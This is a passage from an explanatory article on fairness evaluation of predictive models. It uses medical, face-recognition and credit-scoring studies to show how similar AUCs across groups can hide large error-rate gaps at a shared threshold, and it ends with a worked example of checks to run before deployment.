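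In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a student who had attended schools on Milwaukee's north side similarly wanted the state to use its predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling the children who attend them. The state would then have less need for a threshold for individual students, and false alarms would harm fewer of them.

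## What do studies in medicine and face recognition find at the threshold in use?

In medicine, groups with similar AUCs sometimes have similar error rates at the threshold in use and sometimes very different ones. Face recognition systems usually apply one threshold to everyone. At that threshold, a system can wrongly match two different people many times as often in one group as in another, even when the groups' ROC curves are nearly the same.

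### Where AUC and error rates agree

*Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (Ganta, Kia and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will die within 180 days. Doctors at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York were to use it to decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for care. The test set had 43,274 patients, of whom 11% died. At the threshold the paper reports, the model flags about a third of patients.

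| Patients | Number | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 22,580 | 0.76 | 28% | 30% |
| Black | 8,180 | 0.75 | 32% | 28% |
| Asian | 4,112 | 0.75 | 30% | 30% |
| Other or unknown race | 8,301 | 0.77 | 28% | 29% |

Ganta and colleagues decided in advance to accept the model if the ratios between groups' TPRs, FPRs and selection rates all stayed between 0.80 and 1.25, and all of the ratios did. Under a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11, the model would have failed because of its higher FPR for Black patients. The researchers consider that gap tolerable because a false positive leads only to a conversation, but they warn that doctors may start to ignore alerts for a group that has many false ones.

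A model can also have both a lower AUC and higher error rates for the same group. Colegate, Palipana and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating precision medicine tools in cystic fibrosis for racial and ethnic fairness*, studied a model that predicts sudden losses of lung function, using registry data on 26,392 Americans with cystic fibrosis. They applied one threshold to everyone, chosen to maximise Youden's index overall. For predictions three months ahead, the FNR was 40% for Black patients and 37% for White patients, and the FPR was 39% and 36% respectively. The AUC was also lowest for Black patients. A shift in their scores would have raised one error rate and lowered the other, so the likelier cause is that the scores are less informative for Black patients. Giving each group its own threshold made little difference, as one would expect.

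In the same study, Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients had AUCs of 0.668 and 0.672, and the model was about equally accurate for both. The error rates for patients of other races fit the pattern of a shift better. For predictions six months ahead, their FNR was lower than that of White patients (33% vs. 37%), but their FPR was higher (41% vs. 35%).

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, AUC also reflected a disparity in errors. The models had lower AUCs for women than for men and missed a larger share of women's infections. The difference in AUC was statistically significant for five of the ten models.

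### Missed recurrences of colorectal cancer

Doctors can use a patient's risk of recurrence to decide how closely to monitor them after surgery for colorectal cancer. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, built four versions of a model that predicts this risk, using the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. They set the threshold at a 5% risk of recurrence within three years, which means counting a missed recurrence as 19 times as bad as unnecessary follow-up. One version left out race and ethnicity, while another included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.

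| Patients | Number | AUC, FPR and FNR without race | AUC, FPR and FNR with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,249 | 0.76, 69%, 3% | 0.76, 64%, 8% |
| Black | 554 | 0.79, 65%, 8% | 0.76, 75%, 7% |
| Hispanic | 937 | 0.72, 70%, 12% | 0.71, 76%, 9% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 490 | 0.72, 64%, 10% | 0.71, 82%, 2% |

Without race as a predictor, the model had its highest AUC for Black patients but missed 8% of their recurrences, compared with 3% for White patients. Anyone who looked only at the AUCs would have expected the opposite. For Hispanic patients, the AUC was lower and the model missed a larger share of recurrences, so the two measures are consistent.

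Adding race changed the errors much more than the AUCs. The AUC for White patients stayed at 0.76 while their FNR rose from 3% to 8%. For Asian patients, the AUC fell by 0.01, the FNR dropped from 10% to 2%, and the FPR rose by 18 points. Khor and colleagues also fitted a separate model for each group. Those models' AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, but their FNRs were nearly equal, at 8% to 10%. The FPRs differed by up to 24 points.

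The gaps in FNR are based on few patients. Based on the recurrence rates, the model without race missed recurrences in about 15 Hispanic patients and 7 White patients. The 95% confidence intervals for the FNR are 6.0% to 18.6% for Hispanic patients, 0.8% to 6.2% for White patients, and 2.1% to 15.5% for Black patients, so the difference between Black and White patients could be due to chance.

The model without race would pass the test that Ganta and colleagues used, even with the stricter range. Hispanic patients' FNR is nearly four times that of White patients, but the TPRs are 88% and 97%, a ratio of 0.91. When a model finds nearly all the positives, the ratio of TPRs can be close to 1 even if the groups' FNRs differ greatly. A hospital that cares most about missed recurrences should compare the FNRs.

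For Hispanic patients, following everybody closely would have been better than using any of the four models. Khor and colleagues calculated each model's net benefit, which counts the recurrences it finds and subtracts unnecessary follow-ups, weighted at the 19-to-1 exchange rate. The models scored between 63% and 66% of the maximum for Hispanic patients, while following all of these patients closely scored 67.5%. An AUC of 0.72, which Khor and colleagues label "acceptable", did not make the model worth using for them at that threshold.

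### The dispute over chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling more than 700,000 X-rays. One output, "no finding", means that the X-ray shows no disease. A false positive for that output is a sick patient labeled healthy, who may wait longer for a doctor if a hospital uses the model to prioritize patients. The researchers chose a single threshold that balanced the TPR and the PPV across all patients.

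MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital and is the only one of the three datasets with data on race. In it, the model wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often if they were Black, Hispanic, female, under 20 or insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The rate of this error differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups defined by both race and sex. Groups with higher rates of this error had lower rates of the opposite one, healthy patients classified as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since random noise would have raised both rates.

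Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that we should expect a single threshold to produce such gaps when groups differ in age and disease. In CheXpert, a Stanford collection of X-rays, 7% to 9% of the images of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. Higher scores for "no finding" in younger patients can therefore be accurate.

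Bernhardt and colleagues' second objection is label bias, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If doctors underdiagnose a group, a model that copies their mistakes will seem accurate, and one that detects the disease they missed will seem wrong. If the test labels are correct, the training labels are too, because both are random samples from the same collection, so the model can't have learned underdiagnosis from them. They conclude that this kind of experiment cannot separate bias in the model from bias in the data, but they do not claim that the models are fair.

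The same group then measured AUCs and error rates together. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, chose thresholds that gave an FPR of 20% over all patients. These are the results for 55,262 test X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, for "no finding" and for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs):

| Label and patients | AUC | FPR | FNR | FPR after resampling |
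|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, White | 0.85 | 19% | 25% | 20% |
| No finding, Asian | 0.86 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| No finding, Black | 0.85 | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, White | 0.89 | 22% | 16% | 22% |
| Pleural effusion, Asian | 0.90 | 20% | 16% | 22% |
| Pleural effusion, Black | 0.91 | 15% | 21% | 16% |

The AUCs for "no finding" were almost identical, yet the model labeled 25% of X-rays from sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of those from sick White patients. For pleural effusion, the AUC was highest for Black patients, but the model missed 21% of their effusions, compared with 16% for White patients. Both results mean the model tended to rate Black patients as healthier.

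The last column comes from test sets that Glocker and colleagues resampled so that the races had similar ages and rates of disease. This removed most of the gap for "no finding" but left the gap for pleural effusion. The FPR for "no finding" counts only patients with some disease, so adding or removing healthy patients could not have changed it. The resampling must have narrowed that gap by changing which sick patients were in each group. These results support Bernhardt and colleagues on "no finding" but not on pleural effusion.

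Glocker and colleagues also tested a model trained on CheXpert on the Boston X-rays and found the same FPRs for "no finding", 25% and 19%. They suggest that the gap comes more from the make-up of the test set than from a bias in the model. This test is weaker evidence than the resampling, because Black patients are younger and more often free of findings in both datasets, so either model could have learned the same pattern.

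Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a higher rate of underdiagnosis harms a group even if the cause is a lower rate of disease. They are nevertheless wary of setting a separate threshold for each group, because the number of thresholds multiplies with every characteristic a hospital takes into account, and some groups, such as young Hispanic women on Medicaid, may be too small for a hospital to set one reliably.

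### The same pattern in 117 models

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, asked whether such results were peculiar to a few models. They took nine publicly available image encoders, which turn an X-ray into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each for 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Each of the 117 models had one threshold for all patients, set to find 80% of the positives in validation data. A false positive here is a patient without the finding whom the model flags. The researchers compared the best and worst racial group within each hospital:

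| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUC difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUC difference | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUC difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant FPR difference | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR difference | 12 points | 6 points |
| FPR difference expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

In 60 of the 117 models on MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest TPR, about twice as many models as expected if the two rates were unrelated. Among patients under 40 without the finding, the typical model flagged 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients. Among those with the finding, it flagged 50% of Hispanic patients and 70% of White patients. Scores shifted lower for one group would produce this pattern.

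Balancing the encoder's training data by race did not reduce the disparity. In another set of models, the median FPR difference was 10 points when the encoder was trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group and 9 points when it was trained on the original mix. It was also 9 points for an untrained encoder with random weights.

The AUCs may have differed even though no difference was statistically significant. In MIMIC-CXR, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before a correction for testing many models. FPR can be estimated more precisely than AUC because most X-rays lack any given finding, while the precision of an AUC depends mainly on the rarer positives. Differences in TPR, which also depends on the positives, were not significant in either hospital. Statistical precision therefore explains part of the contrast between the AUC and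 FPR results. In CheXpert, however, the AUC differences were no larger than chance would produce, while the FPR differences were twice as large as chance would produce.

Lotfinia and colleagues applied a similar test to nine published studies of medical images. Only 1 of 34 AUC differences was significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in TPR or FPR. These totals exaggerate the contrast, because 20 of the AUC differences come from one study that contributed no error rates. Only two studies contributed both kinds of difference, one by Glocker and colleagues and one of skin-cancer models. In those, none of the 10 AUC differences between patient groups was significant, but 14 of the 20 error-rate differences were. The skin-cancer study was small and had AUC differences of up to 0.15, so the lack of significance doesn't show that its models ranked both skin tones equally well.

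Many patients have several X-rays, and researchers often mistakenly treat each image as an independent case. When Lotfinia and colleagues did this after assigning races to patients at random, so that no real difference could exist, about half of the tests still showed a "significant" FPR difference. After a correction for repeated images, four of the eight error-rate differences that Glocker and colleagues reported remained significant, including the FPR gap for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR.

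AUC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. Error rates can also differ greatly by age. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of about 20 points in the FPR for "no finding" between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

A higher FPR does not always mean that a model serves a group worse. In *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025) tested tools for detecting a form of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. They used data from 3,368 patients with heart failure. EchoGo Amyloidosis, a commercial tool that reads heart ultrasounds, had an overall AUC of 0.92. At its developers' threshold, the FPR was 18% for Black patients and 8% for White patients, while the FNR was 12% for Black patients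 and 17% for White patients. The disease was five times as common among the Black patients, and a positive result was nearly twice as likely to be correct for them. American doctors miss this disease more often in Black patients, so the researchers gave most weight to the FNR and judged the risk of harm from bias to be low. The FNR for Black patients is based on only 59 people with the disease.

### Face recognition

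The *false match rate* (FMR) of a face recognition system is its FPR, the share of pairs of images of different people whose similarity score reaches the threshold. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is its FNR, the share of pairs of images of the same person whose score falls below the threshold. A false match can let a stranger unlock a phone or lead the police to an innocent person, while a false non-match locks out the phone's owner.

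Operators usually want very few false matches, so they set the threshold far out in the tail of the scores for different people, where a small shift multiplies the errors. Suppose that these scores average 0 and the scores for the same person average 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.72 gives an FMR of 1 in 10,000. In two other groups, all scores are higher by 0.5 or by 1:

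| Shift in scores | AUC | False matches per 10,000 pairs | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99999 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.99999 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.99999 | 33 | 0.05% |

The three ROC curves are identical, but the FMR is 33 times as high in the last group as in the first. If the police compare one photograph with those of 10,000 other people, they can expect one false match in the first group and 33 in the last.

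In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019), Krishnapriya, Bowyer and colleagues tested four algorithms on MORPH, a collection of police booking photographs. At a fixed threshold, African-American faces had a higher false match rate and a lower false non-match rate than Caucasian faces. For one algorithm, this happened even though the scores for same-person and different-person pairs were about equally far apart in both groups. ROC curves compare groups at the same false match rate, but the two groups reached that rate at different thresholds. The researchers therefore concluded that such comparisons are not relevant to a system with a fixed threshold.

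The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In photographs from immigration applications, false match rates tended to be highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. The algorithms are now at least seven years old, so these factors may not hold for current products.

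### How often similar AUCs hid a gap

Five of the clinical studies compare racial or ethnic groups on both AUC and error rates at a shared threshold. The colorectal cancer study and the chest X-ray studies by Glocker and colleagues and by Lotfinia and colleagues found error-rate gaps of at least five percentage points between groups with similar AUCs, or AUCs that the researchers could not tell apart. In the cancer mortality study, and between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients in the cystic fibrosis study, groups with similar AUCs also had similar error rates.

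The five studies are not a random sample of medical models, so the three-in-five figure can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. Researchers who publish error rates by group may do so because they already suspect a problem, and both X-ray studies use data from the same two hospitals. Some of the gaps, such as the one between Black and White patients with colorectal cancer, may also be due to chance.

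## When is a measure over all thresholds the right one?

A measure over all thresholds is the right one when people need to know how well a model ranks cases but cannot yet say where the threshold will fall. Defenders of AUC argue that this is often true of risk scores. Baker and colleagues wrote the fullest defence in April 2024, in reply to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, and disclosed that two of its five authors had helped develop dropout-prediction models that schools use at scale.

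### Do the faults belong to AUC?

Baker and colleagues argue that most of these faults appear whenever people rely on any single metric. Researchers also misuse significance tests and other measures of classification, and a different metric would not have made Wisconsin's dropout warnings more useful to students.

Accuracy supports their case. Take groups A and B again, where B's scores are 0.5 higher, and suppose that half of each group is positive. At a shared threshold of 0.845, a court decides 72% of cases correctly in both groups. Yet group A has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 37%, while group B has an FPR of 37% and an FNR of 20%. Equal accuracies hide this gap just as equal AUCs do. But FPR and FNR are metrics too, and comparing them across groups reveals it. The argument therefore shows only that AUC is no worse in this respect than other measures that combine the two kinds of error.

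Baker and colleagues also object that their opponents treat accuracy as a gold standard and count every disagreement between the two measures against AUC, as in the rankings of ten cases. The objection is fair, because accuracy depends on the base rate. A tool with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% classifies 75% of people correctly if half of them are positive and 87% if a tenth are. But Baker and colleagues go too far when they suggest that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues want to abolish AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues advise developers to choose metrics that suit the task and allow that AUC may be one of them.

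The reply contains one slip. It states that accuracy has no closed-form confidence interval, so that researchers have to estimate one by resampling the data. But on a fixed test set of independent cases, with the threshold set in advance, each decision is simply right or wrong. Accuracy is then a binomial proportion, and if a is the accuracy and n the number of cases, its standard error is

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n).

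For 500 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 76% to 84%. The same formula works for a group's FPR or FNR, with n as the number of its negatives or positives, although small groups need an exact binomial interval. Group AUCs therefore shouldn't be reported instead of group error rates just because their intervals are easy to calculate.

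Baker and colleagues claim that AUC values are comparable across data sets. Howard's data on offenders already qualified this claim, and equal AUCs also do not mean equal consequences. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* estimates that when a tool has an AUC of 0.70, a flag is right about 70% of the time at a base rate of 50%, 25% at a base rate of 10% and 10% at a base rate of 3%. Baker and colleagues themselves caution that if two data sets are imbalanced in opposite directions, similar AUCs can hide opposite trade-offs between the two kinds of error.

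Both sides reject universal AUC cutoffs and reliance on any one metric, and both accept that validating a model by AUC does little to stop it from working well for one group and badly for another. They differ mainly on how to choose a model. Baker and colleagues point out that ranking candidate models requires a single number, and that several metrics will rarely rank the same model first. But developers can set limits on some measures and rank by another, for example by rejecting every model with an FPR gap above five points and then choosing the one with the highest AUC from the rest.

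### When the threshold is unknown

Developers may build a model before the agency has chosen its threshold. The agency may also offer several kinds of help, each with its own costs, or the best threshold may shift as the population changes. Baker and colleagues conclude that a model that works well over a range of thresholds is safer than one tested at a single threshold.

That is sound advice, but even when the threshold is unknown, some values can usually be ruled out. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries disagreed about when to choose more extensive surgery, but their thresholds all lay between 5% and 40%. In 894 women, the model had an AUC of 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold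 of 10%, it flagged 95% of the women with malignant tumours and 36% of those with benign ones.

Net benefit, the measure used in the colorectal cancer study, showed that ADNEX was worth using across that whole range. The AUC could not have shown this, because it would still be 0.91 if every probability were divided by 100. Van Calster and colleagues write that no AUC value makes a model "useful", but they still recommend reporting the AUC, together with a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the scores for each outcome.

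Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that AUC suits an agency that will fill a limited number of places but doesn't yet know how many, because then only the order of the scores matters. If each decision is independent, as with most medical treatment, the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Developers who are unsure of this should average the harm over the plausible thresholds.

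The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), does this for all thresholds from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues restrict it to a range. They raise any prediction below the range to its lower end, lower any prediction above the range to its upper end, and calculate the Brier score. Then they subtract the score perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment. With a range of 5% to 40%, predictions of 1% and 4% count as the same, since both lead to the same decision at every threshold in the range.

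They tried this on breast cancer, where guidelines for prescribing a preventive drug put the risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. Of four models, a logistic regression that included breast density had the highest AUC, at 0.606. A model tuned to a threshold of 2% had an AUC of 0.591 and the worst ordinary Brier score, but it had the best Brier score when only thresholds in the guideline range were counted, about 18% lower than the other three. All four models are poor at ranking women by risk, so the example isn't a reason to use any of them. But choosing by AUC would have meant rejecting the model that was best for this decision.

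AUC is suitable for choosing a model when the number of places is unknown, but equal AUCs across groups don't show that the places will be shared fairly between them. Suppose groups A and B have equal AUCs and 1,000 members each, 100 of them positive, and an agency fills 445 places from one list. It takes 155 people from group A and 290 from group B, reaching 50 of group A's positives and 69 of group B's.

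### When the score is only advice

Many scores go to people who apply no fixed rule, such as a judge who reads a percentage and weighs it with everything else. Kallus and Zhou developed the xAUC partly because risk scores are used for more than yes-or-no decisions. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, go further and argue for judging the fairness of scores separately from decisions. Thresholds may be unknown or change, and sometimes there is no formal decision process to test. Any measure based on decisions also assumes something about how bad each kind of error is. Judging scores separately also makes it easier to find where unfairness comes from.

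On this view, a fair score is equally informative about every group. This requires similar calibration in each group and a similar ability to tell positives from negatives, which its proponents mainly measure with AUC. Neither is enough alone. A model that gives every member of a group the group's base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its members apart, while the flood model that scored every house 0.51 or 0.49 ranked them perfectly but was badly calibrated.

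This is a better standard for advice than AUC alone, since a judge needs "30%" to mean the same for every defendant. But it does not limit the gap in error rates. Petersen and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size, with base rates of two thirds and one third. In a version that is easy to calculate, the number of people in group G at each level of risk rises in proportion to the risk, and group H is the mirror image of G. Every score is exactly right, and both AUCs are 0.80.

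| Shared threshold | Group G's share of those flagged | FPR, G and H | FNR, G and H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 90% and 51% | 1% and 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% and 13% | 13% and 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 10% and 1% | 51% and 90% |

Group G has 67% of the positives, so it gets fewer than its share of the flags at a low threshold and more at a high one. Petersen and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the score, because matching the distributions would make the risk estimates wrong. But they warn that an agency may treat the groups unfairly if it allocates scarce places directly by such a score.

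A weaker signal can have a similar effect. Petersen and colleagues trained a model to predict diagnoses of depression from demographic data and tested it on about 160,000 people in a national registry. AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups. Groups with higher AUCs tended to have more extreme scores, so an agency offering help to those at highest risk would select their members sooner.

### Separate thresholds for each group

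Baker and colleagues also make a fairness argument for AUC. Developers often reduce bias after training by giving each group its own threshold, which requires a model that performs well at many thresholds.

The method, from Hardt and colleagues, works on a finished score without retraining the model. To equalise TPRs alone, a lender needs only one threshold per group. Equalising FPRs as well usually requires the random decisions between two thresholds described earlier.

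To see what this costs, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender that makes money on applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared each policy with the most profitable set of thresholds:

| Policy | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equal TPRs and FPRs | 80.2% |
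| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Equalising both rates is expensive because the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. Equalising the rates also made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy applicants of every race. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in putting the cost on the lender, who can respond by collecting better data. "Default" here meant falling behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan, so the percentages are not forecasts of a real lender's losses.

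As Baker and colleagues say, a shift like group B's stops mattering once each group has its own threshold. But a group AUC is the wrong summary even then, because the error rates that the groups share can be no better than the lower of their two curves allows. Groups A and C both have an AUC of 0.80, but taking the lower curve at each FPR gives an area of only about 0.76. The difference is half of their ABROCA. A developer who plans to set separate thresholds should compare models on that lower curve, in the part that the agency can use.

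This defence of AUC also depends on the agency being able to use separate thresholds. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the method assumes each person's group is known, and many agencies do not record it. The law may also forbid separate thresholds. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars racial discrimination in lending, so an American bank generally could not adopt race-specific thresholds. PATTERN, however, does have separate thresholds for men and women.

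### Partial AUC

Baker et al. and Petersen et al. both suggest a *partial AUC* when only some thresholds matter. This is the area under one stretch of the ROC curve, usually between two FPRs. Dividing it by the width of the stretch gives the average TPR there. For FPRs up to 10%, the average TPR is 30% in group A and 52% in group C, even though their AUCs are equal. Partial AUC can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives an example in which the model with the higher AUC has the lower partial AUC for FPRs between 10% and 20%.

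Partial AUC does not detect a shift in scores between groups. Groups A and B have the same ROC curve, so their partial AUCs are equal over any range of FPRs. Keeping the FPR at or below 10% requires a threshold of at least 1.28 in group A but at least 1.78 in group B. If the agency uses 1.28 for everyone, group B's FPR is 22%, well outside the range the developer examined.

Choosing the range is also difficult. *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) notes that the same FPR limit implies a different TPR limit for each curve. The chosen range may therefore include points where the TPR is unacceptably low, and *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) shows that these points can make the comparison favour the wrong model. It proposes limiting both rates. Van Calster and colleagues object more fundamentally that the highest tolerable FPR depends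 on the TPR and the base rate, so a fixed limit does not follow from the costs of errors. The restricted Brier score avoids this problem by starting from a range of costs, but it needs scores that people can treat as probabilities.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

Precision is another name for the PPV, and recall for the TPR. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Many researchers prefer the area under this curve (AUPRC) for rare events, because a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. McDermott, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 128 papers that call AUPRC the better measure for imbalanced data, and they argue that this claim is wrong.

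Write p for the base rate, and set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn. Then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR,

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR/share of everybody flagged).

Dividing by the share flagged gives false positives more weight at high thresholds, where the model flags few people. Suppose a model ranks ten people and the two positives come second and sixth. Swapping the first two people raises the AUC from 0.69 to 0.75, and so does swapping the fifth and sixth. The AUPRC, approximated as usual by averaging the precision at each positive, rises from 0.42 to 0.67 after the first swap but only to 0.45 after the second.

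If one group has a much higher base rate, its members tend to get most of the highest scores, so a developer who maximises AUPRC will mostly correct mistakes about them. McDermott and colleagues prove this for an extreme case. If the scores are calibrated for the group with the lower base rate and that rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most almost certainly involves only members of the other group.

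They then simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and an AUC of about 0.85 in each. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved overall AUC raised both groups' AUCs. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate, and in the more realistic of two simulations it lowered the other group's AUC. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four data sets, with groups defined by sex and by race, results were mixed where base rates were close. But the bias towards the group with the higher base rate tended to grow with the difference between the rates (correlation 0.71, p = 0.047).

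AUPRC is also unsuitable for comparing groups directly, because a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, or about 0.5 in a group where half are positive and 0.1 in one where a tenth are. McDermott and colleagues would keep it for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests, where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern. They recommend AUC for sharing scarce resources among groups. That is a reasonable choice between the two measures, but the 445 places above show that AUC does not guarantee a fair division.

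### When AUC is enough

AUC is enough for comparing models in research before anyone has proposed a use for them. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), which examines risk tools in criminal justice, considers AUC appropriate only when the goal is an accurate ranking. AUC can also help an agency choose a model when it will fill places from one list but doesn't know how many. None of these uses requires a claim about how errors are distributed across groups.

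A threshold-free measure can support such a claim if it records the largest gap instead of an average. Hardt and colleagues use such a measure to compare two scores. Applied to two groups, it is the largest difference at any threshold between the shares of each group flagged, among either positives or negatives. A value of 3 points would guarantee that neither the FPR nor the FNR differs by more than 3 points at any shared threshold, including one the agency chooses later. Few models will meet that standard where base rates differ. The value is 20 points for groups A and B and 44 for groups G and H, although every score in G and H is exactly right. A low value therefore rules out a large error-rate gap, but a high value doesn't show what causes the gap or how large it is at the threshold in use.

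AUC is not enough when an agency applies one threshold to all groups or knows roughly what that threshold will be, when groups compete for the same places, or when staff read the score as a probability. The same is true when staff see bands instead of numbers, because the edge of each band is a threshold even if a person makes the final decision. COMPAS, PATTERN and Wisconsin's dropout system all sort people into bands, so their developers could not justify relying on AUC by saying they had no threshold to test.

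## What checks would catch the problem before deployment?

A table of each group's errors at the threshold in use would catch the problem, provided that developers compute it on data that nobody used to build the model or choose the threshold. They need to choose the threshold and the tolerated difference between groups before anyone looks at those data, because otherwise they could fit either choice to the result.

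Suppose a hospital wants to send nurses to visit some patients at home after discharge. It has a model that predicts who will be readmitted within 30 days. The test data cover 4,000 patients who speak English and 1,000 who need an interpreter, and a fifth of each group was readmitted. The AUC is 0.85 in both groups, and even for the smaller group the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 0.8. A developer whose only requirement was an AUC above 0.8 in every group would approve the model.

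### Before opening the test data

The hospital starts by writing down what a flag leads to and how bad each kind of error is. Without this, nobody can judge whether a threshold is sensible or which error rate matters most. Its doctors judge that missing a patient who will return is four times as bad as a needless visit, so the formula given earlier sets the threshold at 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. But some would put the ratio at nine to one and others at little more than two to one, which gives a plausible range of thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3. Van Calster and colleagues expect such disagreement, since the weights can vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system.

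Next, the hospital checks the threshold on a separate validation set. Its nurses can visit about a third of patients, and a threshold of 0.2 flags 31%, so the plan is feasible. If the threshold had to come from the data, for instance to fill a fixed number of places, the hospital would choose it on the validation set.

In *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026) used data from 426 children to build an algorithm that helps clinicians diagnose autism in toddlers and to choose its thresholds. They then applied the algorithm and thresholds unchanged to 213 other children. They also specified that, ideally, sensitivity and specificity would each differ by less than 10 percentage points between groups, and the ratio between the groups' predictive values would be above 80%.

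The hospital sets two limits of its own. The groups' FNRs may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and no group's FNR may exceed 30%. It needs the second limit because it could meet the first by making the model worse for the group with the lower FNR. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, likewise favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group over equality regardless of the consequences. The 5-point limit does not come from statistical theory. It allows up to 10 extra missed patients for every 200 who return, and the hospital has to justify that to its patients.

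It also decides how to treat uncertainty. The model passes the first limit only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within 5 points of zero. It fails if the whole interval lies more than 5 points from zero. Any other result counts as undecided.

### The table at the threshold

The developers now apply 0.2 to everybody. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | English speakers | Interpreter patients |
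|---|---|---|
| Returned, flagged | 615 | 120 |
| Returned, not flagged | 185 | 80 |
| Did not return, flagged | 742 | 91 |
| Did not return, not flagged | 2,458 | 709 |
| FNR | 23% (20 to 26) | 40% (33 to 47) |
| FPR | 23% (22 to 25) | 11% (9 to 14) |
| Selection rate | 34% (32 to 35) | 21% (19 to 24) |
| PPV | 45% (43 to 48) | 57% (50 to 63) |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Among patients who return, the model misses 40% of interpreter patients and 23% of English speakers. The gap is 17 points, with an interval from 9 to 24, so the model fails the first limit. It also fails the second, because it missed 80 interpreter patients and would have missed 46 at the English speakers' rate.

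The other rows are there for a reason. The counts let an outsider recompute every rate and see how few people some of them rest on. The selection rate shows who will get the visits. The PPV is higher for interpreter patients, so a nurse who meets only flagged patients would think that the model works better for them. (If some patients had several hospital stays, the developers would have to compute the intervals by patient, as with repeated X-rays.)

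### Calibration near the threshold

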